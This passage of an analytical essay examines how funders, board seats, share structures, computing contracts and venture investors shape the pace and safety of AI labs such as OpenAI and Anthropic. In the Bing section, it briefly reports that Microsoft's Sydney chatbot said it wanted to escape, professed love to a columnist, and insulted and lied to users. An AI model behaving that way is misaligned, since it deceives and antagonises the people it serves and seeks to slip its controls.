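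Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board that year. She left after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023, and nobody from Open Philanthropy replaced her, so Open Philanthropy seems to have had no lasting right to choose a director. The grant therefore gave it one vote on the board for about four years, and perhaps some influence over who came next.

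Only the review question about OpenAI's position is easy to answer, since OpenAI clearly remained a leading lab. The best outside evidence on the other questions is the departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI in 2020, while Karnofsky was still a director. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that they left partly because they thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety. OpenAI might have been even less careful without Karnofsky, but some of its most safety-minded staff evidently didn't think his presence was enough.

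One defender of the grant argued that it had succeeded when OpenAI promised, in July 2023, to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment over four years. A sceptic replied that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, a fifth of its 2023 computing power would be less than a thousandth of its 2027 total. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in 2024. The promise is also weak evidence for what Karnofsky's board seat achieved, because he had left the board about two years earlier.

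### Observer seats and shares without votes

Anthropic's early investors had less formal power than Karnofsky. Tallinn and Moskovitz reportedly had observer seats on its board. An observer can attend meetings and read the board papers but cannot vote, and the directors can usually ask an observer to leave. An observer may hear about a launch early enough to argue against it but cannot block it.

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board, but when Google bought the company in 2014, it gained the power to decide who ran it. He didn't take a board seat at Anthropic. According to Semafor, he argued for appointing Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher at Open Philanthropy, because he wanted a director who would represent his worries. Muehlhauser joined the board and stepped down in 2024, at about the time Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, became a director.

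Bankman-Fried's companies paid Anthropic almost 17 times as much as Open Philanthropy had granted OpenAI, but received only non-voting shares. The shares amounted to about 7.8 percent of Anthropic when a court let the bankrupt exchange FTX sell them in 2024, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The lack of votes turned out to be a safeguard, because FTX's administrators had to raise money for its creditors and could have sold voting shares to buyers with no interest in safety. A funder who obtains voting shares to promote safety can't assume that the next holder will use them for the same purpose.

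By April 2023 Tallinn had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, hoping to steer AI towards safety and to "displace money that doesn't care". He told Semafor, "Plan A failed." He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded hadn't signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Anthropic said its policy is not to sign petitions.

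A lab's refusal to sign a letter is only weak evidence that an investor had no influence on it. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, and said it had delayed the release of its chatbot Claude because of safety concerns. He thought the plan had failed because the labs were advancing so quickly that even conscientious ones could no longer keep AI under control. This admission is more serious than a complaint about one company, because it means an investor could back careful people and still not get a safe outcome.

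Taking the place of a careless investor also differs from buying influence, because a patient investor can leave the founders free to be cautious without having a vote. Whether that helps depends on what the founders do with their freedom.

### Anthropic's share classes and its trust

Anthropic's founders have since secured much of that freedom in the company's rules. Its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, described five classes of shares in October 2026. The table draws on International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

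| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| F | A company whose members are the seven founders | A single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
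| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |

The founders decide by majority how to use their Class F share, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* explains. Four people can therefore outvote every other shareholder on the matters it covers, including shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A column in The Business Times notes that the founders' share keeps its 50.1 percent however many new shares Anthropic issues. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears. A large enough majority of the founders can also give it up sooner.

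The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic designed the trust to represent the company's public mission, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. In principle, this protects safety better than one director who favored it would, because the trust's directors can outvote the others and the trust doesn't have to please investors.

The independence of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has limits, though. Anthropic says the trustees choose their successors "in consultation with the company". They don't have to be experts on AI risk. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the trustee Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with his work at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to take a government job. The business ethicist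 Ewan Kingston counted three trustees in 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, the foreign policy expert Richard Fontaine, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. He thought they represented foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the danger of losing control of AI less well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly concluded that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

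It may not matter that no trustee is an alignment researcher if the trustees appoint directors who understand the subject or listen to people who do. But a trustee who can't judge a technical warning has to rely on somebody else's account of it, often the company's.

### Who could stop a training run or a launch

Anthropic's executives make the initial decision on whether to train or release a system. The board can overrule them or replace the chief executive. It has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the committee's members in October 2026 as the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. But stopping a launch against the chief executive's wishes would presumably take a majority of the whole board, which his sister Daniela Amodei chairs. She also sits on the committee that helps select directors.

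If the board refused to act, the trust could remove the directors it had elected and appoint others. NDTV Profit points out that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the new directors would have to do that or order the company to stop. This makes the trust better suited to changing the company's general course than to stopping a launch planned for the following week.

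The founders might not accept such a decision. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, a stop order would last only as long as they tolerated it. The trust's position should strengthen once the founders' special share is gone, because ordinary shareholders would then need 85 percent of all Class A shares to take back the trust's seats.

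Amazon and Google can't stop a launch by voting, and neither can the public shareholders, even if they all agree. A lender can have more say than either, because lenders often negotiate reporting duties and vetoes before they lend. Strategic partners have similar leverage through their contracts for computing power, although they may want to use that leverage to speed up a launch.

At OpenAI in 2017, the nonprofit's board had the final say, and Karnofsky was one of several directors, so he could stop a training run only by persuading enough of the others.

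### How control affects blame

Karnofsky was still a director in 2019, when OpenAI set up its capped-profit company and accepted Microsoft's first investment. Unlike an ordinary donor, a director can't say that OpenAI made these decisions without consulting him. If Karnofsky supported them, he shares responsibility for their consequences, good or bad. If he opposed them, he has a better defence, although one could still ask whether he should have resigned or spoken out. Even a director who would lose a vote can argue for a delay or ask for more testing.

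A funder who claims influence over a lab takes on more responsibility for what the lab does. It would be inconsistent for Open Philanthropy to take credit for OpenAI's safety precedents because it had a board seat, but deny responsibility for the lab's commercial turn, unless it could show that it pushed for the precedents and resisted the commercial turn.

Someone who bought a few Anthropic shares in November 2026 has too little control to be blamed for failing to stop a launch, or to justify the purchase as a way to influence safety. They need a different defence, such as that the money made no difference or that Anthropic deserved support as the more careful company.

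Lack of control is also a poor excuse for a large funder who could have asked for it. Bankman-Fried's companies may have had good reasons to accept shares without votes, including the founders' wish to protect Anthropic from its investors. But a funder who deliberately leaves every decision to the founders is responsible for choosing to rely on their judgement.

The influence defence also fits badly with the replaceability defence, because a lab has little reason to offer influence to somebody whose money it can easily get elsewhere. Moskovitz uses both, and they are compatible because, as he points out, young organisations routinely give seats to major backers. However, if OpenAI offered the seat in return for Open Philanthropy's endorsement rather than its cash, showing that the cash was replaceable is not enough to defend the grant.

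Even if the grant bought influence, that benefit has to be weighed against how much the grant sped up the race. In an online debate, one defender imagined that the grant had made the race 0.001 percent faster and OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment, and called this an amazingly good trade. His critic guessed that a speed-up of 0.1 percent would outweigh the same gain in focus, but said that a decent counterargument could change his mind. The defender thought that the real speed-up was far more than 0.001 percent. Neither had a way to weigh focus against speed, and the value of a lab's focus on alignment depends on whether the resulting research prevents an accident or merely makes the lab's products more useful.

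### Influence that leaves no record

Moskovitz reasonably replies to the demand for evidence that it is hard to establish what difference any one director made. If Karnofsky talked Altman out of a risky plan over lunch, the plan would never have reached the board, and there would be no record of a vote on it. Directors must also keep many discussions confidential. We should therefore expect little public evidence even if the seat was worth having, so the lack of it since 2017 does not show that the seat was worthless.

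Still, the lack of public evidence should somewhat lower our confidence that the grant did good. Open Philanthropy promised itself a review of this question, and it could presumably describe some changes without revealing secrets, such as whether OpenAI had ever delayed a release because of Karnofsky's objections. The grant's size and OpenAI's later success are public, but the grant's benefits remain mostly private, so outsiders have to take them on trust. Any funder with access to a lab's leaders could claim similar benefits. Amazon could say that its executives privately urge caution on Anthropic, but few people would accept this as a justification for investing billions of dollars.

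It is also unclear how much a funder has to pay for this kind of influence. Semafor reports that Tallinn met regularly with Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and offered to support its safety research, but in the end gave it no money. If conversation was enough, Open Philanthropy might have gained the same influence for much less than $30 million, or for nothing. Open Philanthropy could answer that a director sees budgets and plans that a visitor doesn't, and that people listen more carefully to someone with a vote. That is probably true, but it would mean that the influence came mainly from the board seat rather than from private persuasion. In that case, OpenAI's board minutes from 2017 to 2021 should show at least which decisions came to a vote and whether Karnofsky ever dissented.

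## How corporate partners create pressure to launch

Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but a strategic partner can still affect when a lab releases its systems through its contracts with the lab and the products it builds on the lab's models. A partner that hurries a lab in this way contributes to the capabilities race separately from its investment. It is responsible for what it asked the lab to do, even if someone else would have supplied the money.

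### Where the pressure comes from

Partners usually sell computing power under contracts that run for years. If a lab has promised to pay for a fixed amount whether or not it uses it, the lab needs revenue to cover the bill, and releasing a new model is an obvious way to get it. The contract may therefore create pressure to launch even if the partner never asks for a release. Good evidence of this pressure would be a budget or an email showing that the lab's leaders chose a release date because a payment was coming due.

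A partner may also have built a product, such as a search engine or an office assistant, around the lab's model and planned its sales around a set date. Evidence of this pressure would be the partner asking for earlier delivery or launching the product against the lab's advice.

Exclusive rights can add to the pressure to launch. When only one company may sell a lab's models, its advantage lasts only until competitors catch up, so a delay uses up part of it. The lab also finds it harder to refuse the company's requests because it can't switch partners. But exclusivity can also slow a lab down. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* describes a lawsuit in which users claim that Microsoft undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge dismissed their antitrust claim but let others proceed. If the users are right about the facts, OpenAI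 might have moved faster with several suppliers. Comparing its releases before and after it found other suppliers could help test this, although much else changed in the same years.

A corporate partner may also want a launch to keep up with its own rivals, whether or not the model is ready. Microsoft, for example, invested in OpenAI in 2019 partly because it feared falling behind Google. Internal messages about a competitor's plans would show this motive, but not whether the competitor sped up in response.

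Finally, some partners pay in stages. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists an April 2026 commitment from Amazon of $5 billion upfront and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones. Most of Amazon's $50 billion commitment to OpenAI has similar conditions. Such terms reward a lab for reaching its milestones sooner, and their existence is public knowledge. How much they hurry a lab depends on what the milestones are and how badly the lab needs the money.

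### Microsoft and the launch of Bing's chatbot

After its first $1 billion for OpenAI, Microsoft added $2 billion in 2021 and about $10 billion under an agreement it announced in January 2023. These amounts make up the $13 billion that the Miami Herald reports for the period.

On 7 February 2023, about two weeks after announcing the last of these investments, Microsoft introduced a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Bing was then far behind Google (O'Brien, 2023, *Microsoft CEO says it’s important for AI to have ‘human preferences’*). Satya Nadella had overseen engineering when Microsoft was building Bing in the mid-2000s. Bass (2023) reported that he saw AI as another opportunity to challenge Google and thought Google's dominance would matter less this time.

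Nadella openly wanted a reaction from Google. He called the company the "800-pound gorilla" of search and hoped that it would come out and show that it could dance. "I want people to know that we made them dance," he added, as quoted by Bove (2023) in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*. Executives rarely say so plainly that they want a competitor to speed up.

Nadella's remarks are strong evidence of his intent but weaker evidence of his effect on Google. Google had been on a "code red" since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to Bove, and it announced its chatbot Bard the day before the Bing event. So Google was already hurrying because of a product that OpenAI had launched itself. But Fortune (2023) reported that the speed of Microsoft's launch caught Google off guard, so Microsoft probably added to the pressure. Later that year he described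 his challenge to Google as "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

Within days, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it loved him. TechYes describes it insulting and lying to other users, sulking, and claiming to identify its enemies. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns because the trouble mostly came in long ones. The company then needed months of work before it could safely allow long conversations again.

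According to TechYes, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's team had warned Microsoft to move slowly and told it that reducing the chatbot's strange answers might take time. Microsoft went ahead anyway. The chatbot used a version of GPT-4, so Microsoft made the model available to the public before OpenAI released it under its own name in March. Microsoft also had its own experience to draw on, having withdrawn another chatbot, Tay, within a day in 2016 because it was repeating abuse that Twitter users had taught it.

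Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in a blog post quoted by Semafor that researchers, policy experts and engineers had worked together to study the possible harms and find ways to reduce them. This may well be true, but a company can test a system thoroughly and still launch it too early if it doesn't act on the results, or if it tests only short conversations and its customers have long ones.

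As far as is known, nobody suffered serious harm from Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Its launch matters more because it differs from what critics of strategic partners usually describe, in which the partner pressures the lab and the lab gives in. Microsoft had a licence and a product of its own, so it could launch without first persuading OpenAI that the model was ready.

### The test in India

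Microsoft had tested a version of the chatbot, called "Sidney", on the public in India in November 2022. Fortune (2023) and Windows Central both found that users there had complained of similar behaviour months before the columnist's conversation. Microsoft could have read these complaints before the February launch, which makes the launch harder to excuse.

The more serious allegation is that this test used GPT-4 and bypassed a safety review. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to examine powerful models before release. Microsoft (2023) told the British government before that year's AI safety summit that the companies had established the board's processes in 2021, agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, and used the process on GPT-4.

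According to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, Microsoft ran the Indian test without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Altman reportedly attended a meeting of OpenAI's directors without mentioning the test, and one of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach had been "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam also says that OpenAI's leadership didn't know about the test at the time. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it, unless the advice came from less senior staff or "leadership" means the directors.

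Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw first told the New York Times that the tests in India hadn't involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. The evidence on whether the safety board should have cleared the test first, and on who at OpenAI knew, still comes from the investigation's sources, and Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputes the allegations. Microsoft's statement to the British government fits both accounts, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the wider launch.

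If the account is accurate, Microsoft agreed to a procedure designed for this situation and then ignored it, which is worse than just launching early. Somebody at OpenAI would also be at fault for not telling the directors, who couldn't object to a test they hadn't heard of.

### Musk's suit and the present partnership

In his lawsuit against OpenAI's leaders, Musk also claimed that Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach of charitable trust by investing in OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages redirected to a charitable trust.

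Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jurors never considered whether Microsoft had aided a breach, because they found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict of 18 May 2026 was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it two days later and dismissed the claim against Microsoft as well. Microsoft welcomed the decision and said the facts had "long been clear", but the court did not decide whether Microsoft had behaved properly.

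Musk has promised to appeal, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). But Mondaq's legal review *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that, as of August 2026, the court hadn't issued the separate final judgment he needed to do so. The court was still considering his claims that Microsoft and OpenAI had restricted competition through an exclusive licence, exclusive supply of computing power, and limits on OpenAI's investors backing rivals. The judge doubted these claims because competition in AI is fierce, but she asked for fuller arguments before deciding and appointed a mediator.

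Even a finding against Microsoft would have shown little about the race. In American civil law, aiding usually requires that someone else committed a legal wrong, that the helper actually knew about it, and that the help was substantial. The alleged wrong was breaking a promise about what a charity's money was for. Whether Microsoft helped break that promise is a separate question from whether it endangered anyone by launching Bing recklessly, and it could have done either without the other. Moral responsibility also has no filing deadline and does not require actual knowledge, since a company can be to blame for a danger it carelessly failed to notice.

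Microsoft and OpenAI have since loosened their exclusive arrangement. Under an agreement of October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company and could use its models until 2032. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on supplying OpenAI's computing power, but OpenAI promised to buy an additional $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The companies relaxed the terms further in 2026, and OpenAI can now sell its models through other clouds. Microsoft therefore has less control over how OpenAI's technology reaches the public than it had in 2023, but OpenAI has committed to spend much more.

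### Anthropic's computing contracts

Anthropic's prospectus shows how large such bills can be. An amendment filed on 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Other published totals are lower, partly because they come from earlier documents and partly because they count different contracts. Reuters calculated that about 80 percent of $518 billion in an earlier confidential version was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

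Anthropic owes minimum amounts to three companies that have also invested in it, including $110 billion to Amazon. The figures in the table come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Partner | Minimum payment | Period | Average per year | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
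| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | The same, and Anthropic can cancel only over a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Anthropic can cancel over a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

Companies that invest in AI developers often sell services to them too. AllMind notes that when Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic committed to spending $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's minimum spending commitment has since risen to about nine times Microsoft's maximum investment.

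Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many pay for what they use and can leave at short notice. Anthropic comes close to admitting that its contracts push it to sell when it tells investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

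Fixed computing contracts make delay more expensive, even though Anthropic owes Google the same amount whether it releases a model now or holds it back for three months. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion a month. If Anthropic paid for computing only when it used it, each month of delay would cost about $850 million, because it would save about $150 million on computing. If it has already paid for the computing and has no other use for it, each month of delay costs the full $1 billion, or about 18 percent more.

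The larger effect is the risk of running out of money, though this looks small for now. Anthropic had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit before its listing, and it owes $70.7 billion on its commitments in the year to September 2027. It expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to fall due before the end of 2030, so its bills after that first year will average roughly $117 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $68 billion a year, and computing took 58% of that revenue, up from 48% the quarter before. Anthropic could therefore probably afford to hold back a model in 2027, but by 2029 a long delay could threaten the company unless its revenue had grown a great deal.

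Anthropic has tried to protect itself against this. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of the growth it thinks possible, so that it can still pay if demand falls short. It has also signed some looser contracts, including one that InterCapital describes as worth up to $45 billion and open to either side to leave with 90 days' notice. A contract like that puts far less pressure on a lab than Amazon's does, even though the headline figure is similar to Microsoft's.

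It is also unclear whether a need for revenue leads to hasty launches in particular. Anthropic could instead sell more access to its existing models, and it says demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power. It treats that computing power as one shared pool and uses at least two thirds of it for training, research and internal work. If it delayed a launch, the spare capacity would probably go to research, some on safety and much on training the next model. The contracts may therefore speed up the race by making more training possible, whether or not any release comes early.

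No public document shows that Anthropic moved a launch earlier because of a payment to a partner. The contracts show only that it has a motive to do so. The evidence for Microsoft's part in the Bing launch is much stronger.

### When partners slow a lab down

Partners sometimes delay releases. *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk's Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan A, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Microsoft offered Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI, only as a limited preview because of safety concerns. Microsoft had moved quickly to offer new models earlier that year, so the slower rollout was a deliberate choice. It gave up fairly little by waiting, since it had plenty of other models to sell. With Bing in 2023, being cautious would have meant losing the lead it had just gained over Google.

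A partner can also slow a lab unintentionally by supplying computing capacity late, because labs train and sell less while they wait for chips. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned.

Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier" because models were improving faster than the means of controlling them. Nadella responded in September 2026 by calling for "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right, according to Asianet Newsable. This was a clear change from when he talked about making Google dance, but his post didn't commit Microsoft to delaying any product. He also argued in it that a handful of companies shouldn't control AI, a position that suits a company selling access to many different models. The investor Michael Burry dismissed the calls for pacing as self-serving, since a slowdown would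 protect the companies already in front. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, but the test of Nadella's sincerity will be whether Microsoft holds back a product when a competitor doesn't.

The labs' own leaders are often in a hurry too. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, its safety team had so little time for testing that it agreed with executives to release an earlier version if the tests found anything alarming. An OpenAI representative quoted in the Sun Journal said the team had the executives' full support. Nothing in that account suggests that Microsoft set the timetable. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic won't slow down unless its competitors do. The company also tells investors that it will lose to those competitors if it fails to use AI to improve its own AI. Those pressures come from rival labs and would remain even if Amazon and Google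 cancelled every minimum payment.

### Dividing responsibility between a partner and a lab

Suppose a partner asks a lab to release a model in May instead of September, and the lab agrees and drops four months of testing. Each is responsible for all four months of lost testing, because either could have prevented the early release. The partner's pressure lessens the lab's blame only if refusing would have required a sacrifice the lab couldn't reasonably be expected to make. A lab that would have lost a little revenue has almost no excuse. One that faced bankruptcy has a better excuse, though it must still explain why it signed a contract that left it so exposed.

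A partner's share of responsibility depends mostly on what it asked for and what it knew. A company that sells computing power on ordinary terms is a bit like a landlord whose tenant overworks to pay the rent. The landlord contributes to the tenant's exhaustion but does nothing wrong by charging rent. The landlord is harder to excuse if he knows that the tenant is a surgeon operating without sleep. Amazon, Google and Microsoft know what Anthropic builds, and they have read its warnings about the dangers and the need for revenue.

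Microsoft bears most of the responsibility for the Bing launch, because it chose the date, had reason to expect the problems and reportedly ignored a warning. OpenAI bears some because it licensed a powerful model to a company that could launch it over OpenAI's objections. Anthropic, rather than its partners, bears most of the responsibility for its contracts, because it wanted the capacity, negotiated the terms and decides what to release. There is no public evidence that a partner has pressed Anthropic to hurry.

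The partners could still make it easier for Anthropic to wait. They could, for example, let a lab postpone its minimum payments while it holds back a model for safety reasons that an outside evaluator has confirmed. The partners would have to pay for the data centres in the meantime, and a lab might be tempted to claim a safety problem when its sales were poor. But a partner that calls for deliberate pacing, as Nadella has, could reasonably be expected to offer these terms.

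## How venture investors shape the pace and the rules

Most venture funds affect the capabilities race mainly by attaching conditions to their money and by spending on politics. They sell nothing to the labs they invest in, so they lack the long supply contracts that let Amazon or Microsoft put pressure on a lab. Their interest in speed comes from how they earn their returns.

### Why a fund prefers speed

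Most young companies return little or nothing to their investors, so a fund depends on a few very large successes. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies. If fifteen return nothing and four return only what the fund invested, the last must return $560 million, 56 times the investment, to triple the fund's money. A fund therefore has little reason to back a company that grows slowly and safely. Stanciuc (2026), in *Thrive Capital’s first investor letter*, reports that one fund run by Thrive, a New York venture firm, has grown to about $3.7 billion through its bets on OpenAI and SpaceX.

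Speed also matters because a fund has a limited life and its managers advertise their yearly returns when they raise their next fund. An investment that grows tenfold in five years earns 58 percent a year. If the same gain takes six months longer, the return falls to 52 percent a year. A fund can sell earlier to another investor, as Thrive was doing with part of its OpenAI stake in August 2026, but the buyer will pay more if the lab seems to be ahead of its rivals.

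Finally, a fund can lose only what it invested, while the harm to other people has no such limit. For example, a hypothetical fund has paid $100 million for a tenth of a lab. The lab will certainly be worth $3 billion if it tests its next system thoroughly. If it hurries, it has a 20 percent chance of being worth $25 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Hurrying also brings a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage to outsiders. The table gives the average results, assuming customers gain $1 billion from getting the system early.

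| | Careful plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fund's tenth of the lab | $300 million | $500 million |
| Whole lab | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| Extra benefit to customers | None | $1 billion |
| Damage to outsiders | None | $5 billion |
| Total for everyone | $3 billion | $1 billion |

The fund gains $200 million by choosing the fast plan, although the world as a whole loses $2 billion. If the fund had to pay a tenth of any damage, the fast plan would be worth nothing to it on average, and it would prefer the careful one.

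A ceiling on returns could have the same effect. If the fund could earn at most ten times its investment, its stake under the fast plan would be worth only $200 million on average. OpenAI's capped-profit company had such a ceiling, but for the first investors it was 100 times their investment, too high to change anything in this example. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in a 2019 email quoted by GeekWire that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she doubted it was "terribly constraining".

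The conclusion depends on the invented numbers. With an accident risk of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the fast plan would be better for both the fund and the world. Fund managers also have reputations to protect, and a serious accident could destroy the value of their other holdings. But the example shows why a fund's willingness to take a risk is poor evidence that the risk is worth taking for everyone else.

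### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, Thrive, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global were trying to get him back, according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman*, which relied on unnamed sources.

The funds could not vote to overrule the board. Mathews (2023) reports in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that most of them had invested that April through a $300 million tender offer, in which investors buy shares from existing holders. The deal gave them a share of future profits but no control. Her sources said some were considering suing the board.

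Their best leverage came from a second tender offer that Thrive was about to lead, at a valuation of $86 billion for OpenAI. NDTV reported that Thrive hadn't yet sent the money and had made clear to OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect what Thrive did. According to Znews' *Sự thật về cha đẻ ChatGPT*, a later New Yorker investigation reported that Thrive's founder, Joshua Kushner, suspended the deal and said he would complete it only if Altman returned.

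This money would have gone to employees, not to OpenAI, so withholding it threatened the staff's wealth. Meanwhile, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and had the papers ready to set up a subsidiary for them. The employees therefore had a financial reason to want Altman back and somewhere to go if the board refused. Nearly all of the more than 700 staff signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned within five days, and Nover reported in *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale* that the share sale was then set to go ahead.

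Some of this is much better established than the rest:

| What investors did | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Microsoft prepared a subsidiary and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff | Text messages filed in court, public statements and Nadella's testimony |
| Microsoft's executives gave opinions on possible new directors | Text messages filed in court and Nadella's testimony |
| Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, opposed the board | His own article and an interview with Bloomberg News |
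| Thrive and Tiger Global worked for Altman's return | Unnamed sources |
| Thrive made its share purchase depend on Altman's return | Unnamed sources in 2023 and the New Yorker's later investigation |
| Several funds considered suing the board | Unnamed sources, though Khosla spoke openly of a possible "multi-month legal battle" |

Musk's lawyer said outside court that Nadella had played a key role in reinstating Altman and choosing the new board. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nadella denied demanding the reinstatement and said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI. He did oppose two board candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to competitors. According to GeekWire, he testified that OpenAI insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them.

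It is hard to say whether the investors sped up the race by helping Altman return. The board didn't claim to have dismissed him to stop a dangerous launch. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who removed him, testified that he thought Altman's conduct was bad for the safe development of AI. But Sutskever regretted the decision within days and voted to bring Altman back. A law firm later investigated the affair but produced no written report, according to Znews, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the board had good grounds.

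The investors may not have been decisive either. Microsoft's Kevin Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign, and some of them were surely acting out of loyalty. But three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats, and later directors would know they could lose theirs if they used the same power. The investors who pressed for this outcome share responsibility for making the board's main safeguard harder to use, even if they were right about Altman.

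The week before four directors removed OpenAI's chief executive, Khosla dismissed worries about the company's structure. "If you're talking about changing the world, who freaking cares?" he told a conference, as quoted in Semafor's *How effective altruism led to a crisis at OpenAI*. The structure soon mattered to him, because it allowed the directors to act without asking investors.

### Money that depended on a new corporate form

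OpenAI's investors later wrote their preferences about its structure into their contracts. Reuters reported that investors in the October 2024 round, which Thrive led, could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't become a more conventional for-profit company within two years.

SoftBank set a similar condition when it agreed in March 2025 to lead a round of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. SoftBank announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. GeekWire, drawing on court documents, reports that a SoftBank-led financing could not proceed at all without the restructuring. On either account, OpenAI stood to lose at least $20 billion by missing the deadline. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's approval to restructure, which Microsoft gave as part of a wider deal with OpenAI.

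OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became a minority shareholder but kept the right to appoint the company's directors. The agreement also removed the ceiling on Microsoft's returns. This restored the full reward for a risky success, which strengthened the incentive in the example above, at least in principle.

OpenAI's leaders also wanted the change, because they expected it to help them raise more money, so the investors weren't forcing it on them. The investors did set a deadline for it and make failure very expensive, though neither condition required OpenAI to launch anything by a certain date. Mira Murati's deposition is better evidence of commercial pressure. She said Altman had told her in 2022 that reaching $100 million in revenue was important for keeping Microsoft's investment coming.

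### Spending against regulation

In August 2025, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, with $100 million (Moore, 2025, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*). Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies and a16z had used to support friendly candidates and attack critics in 2024.

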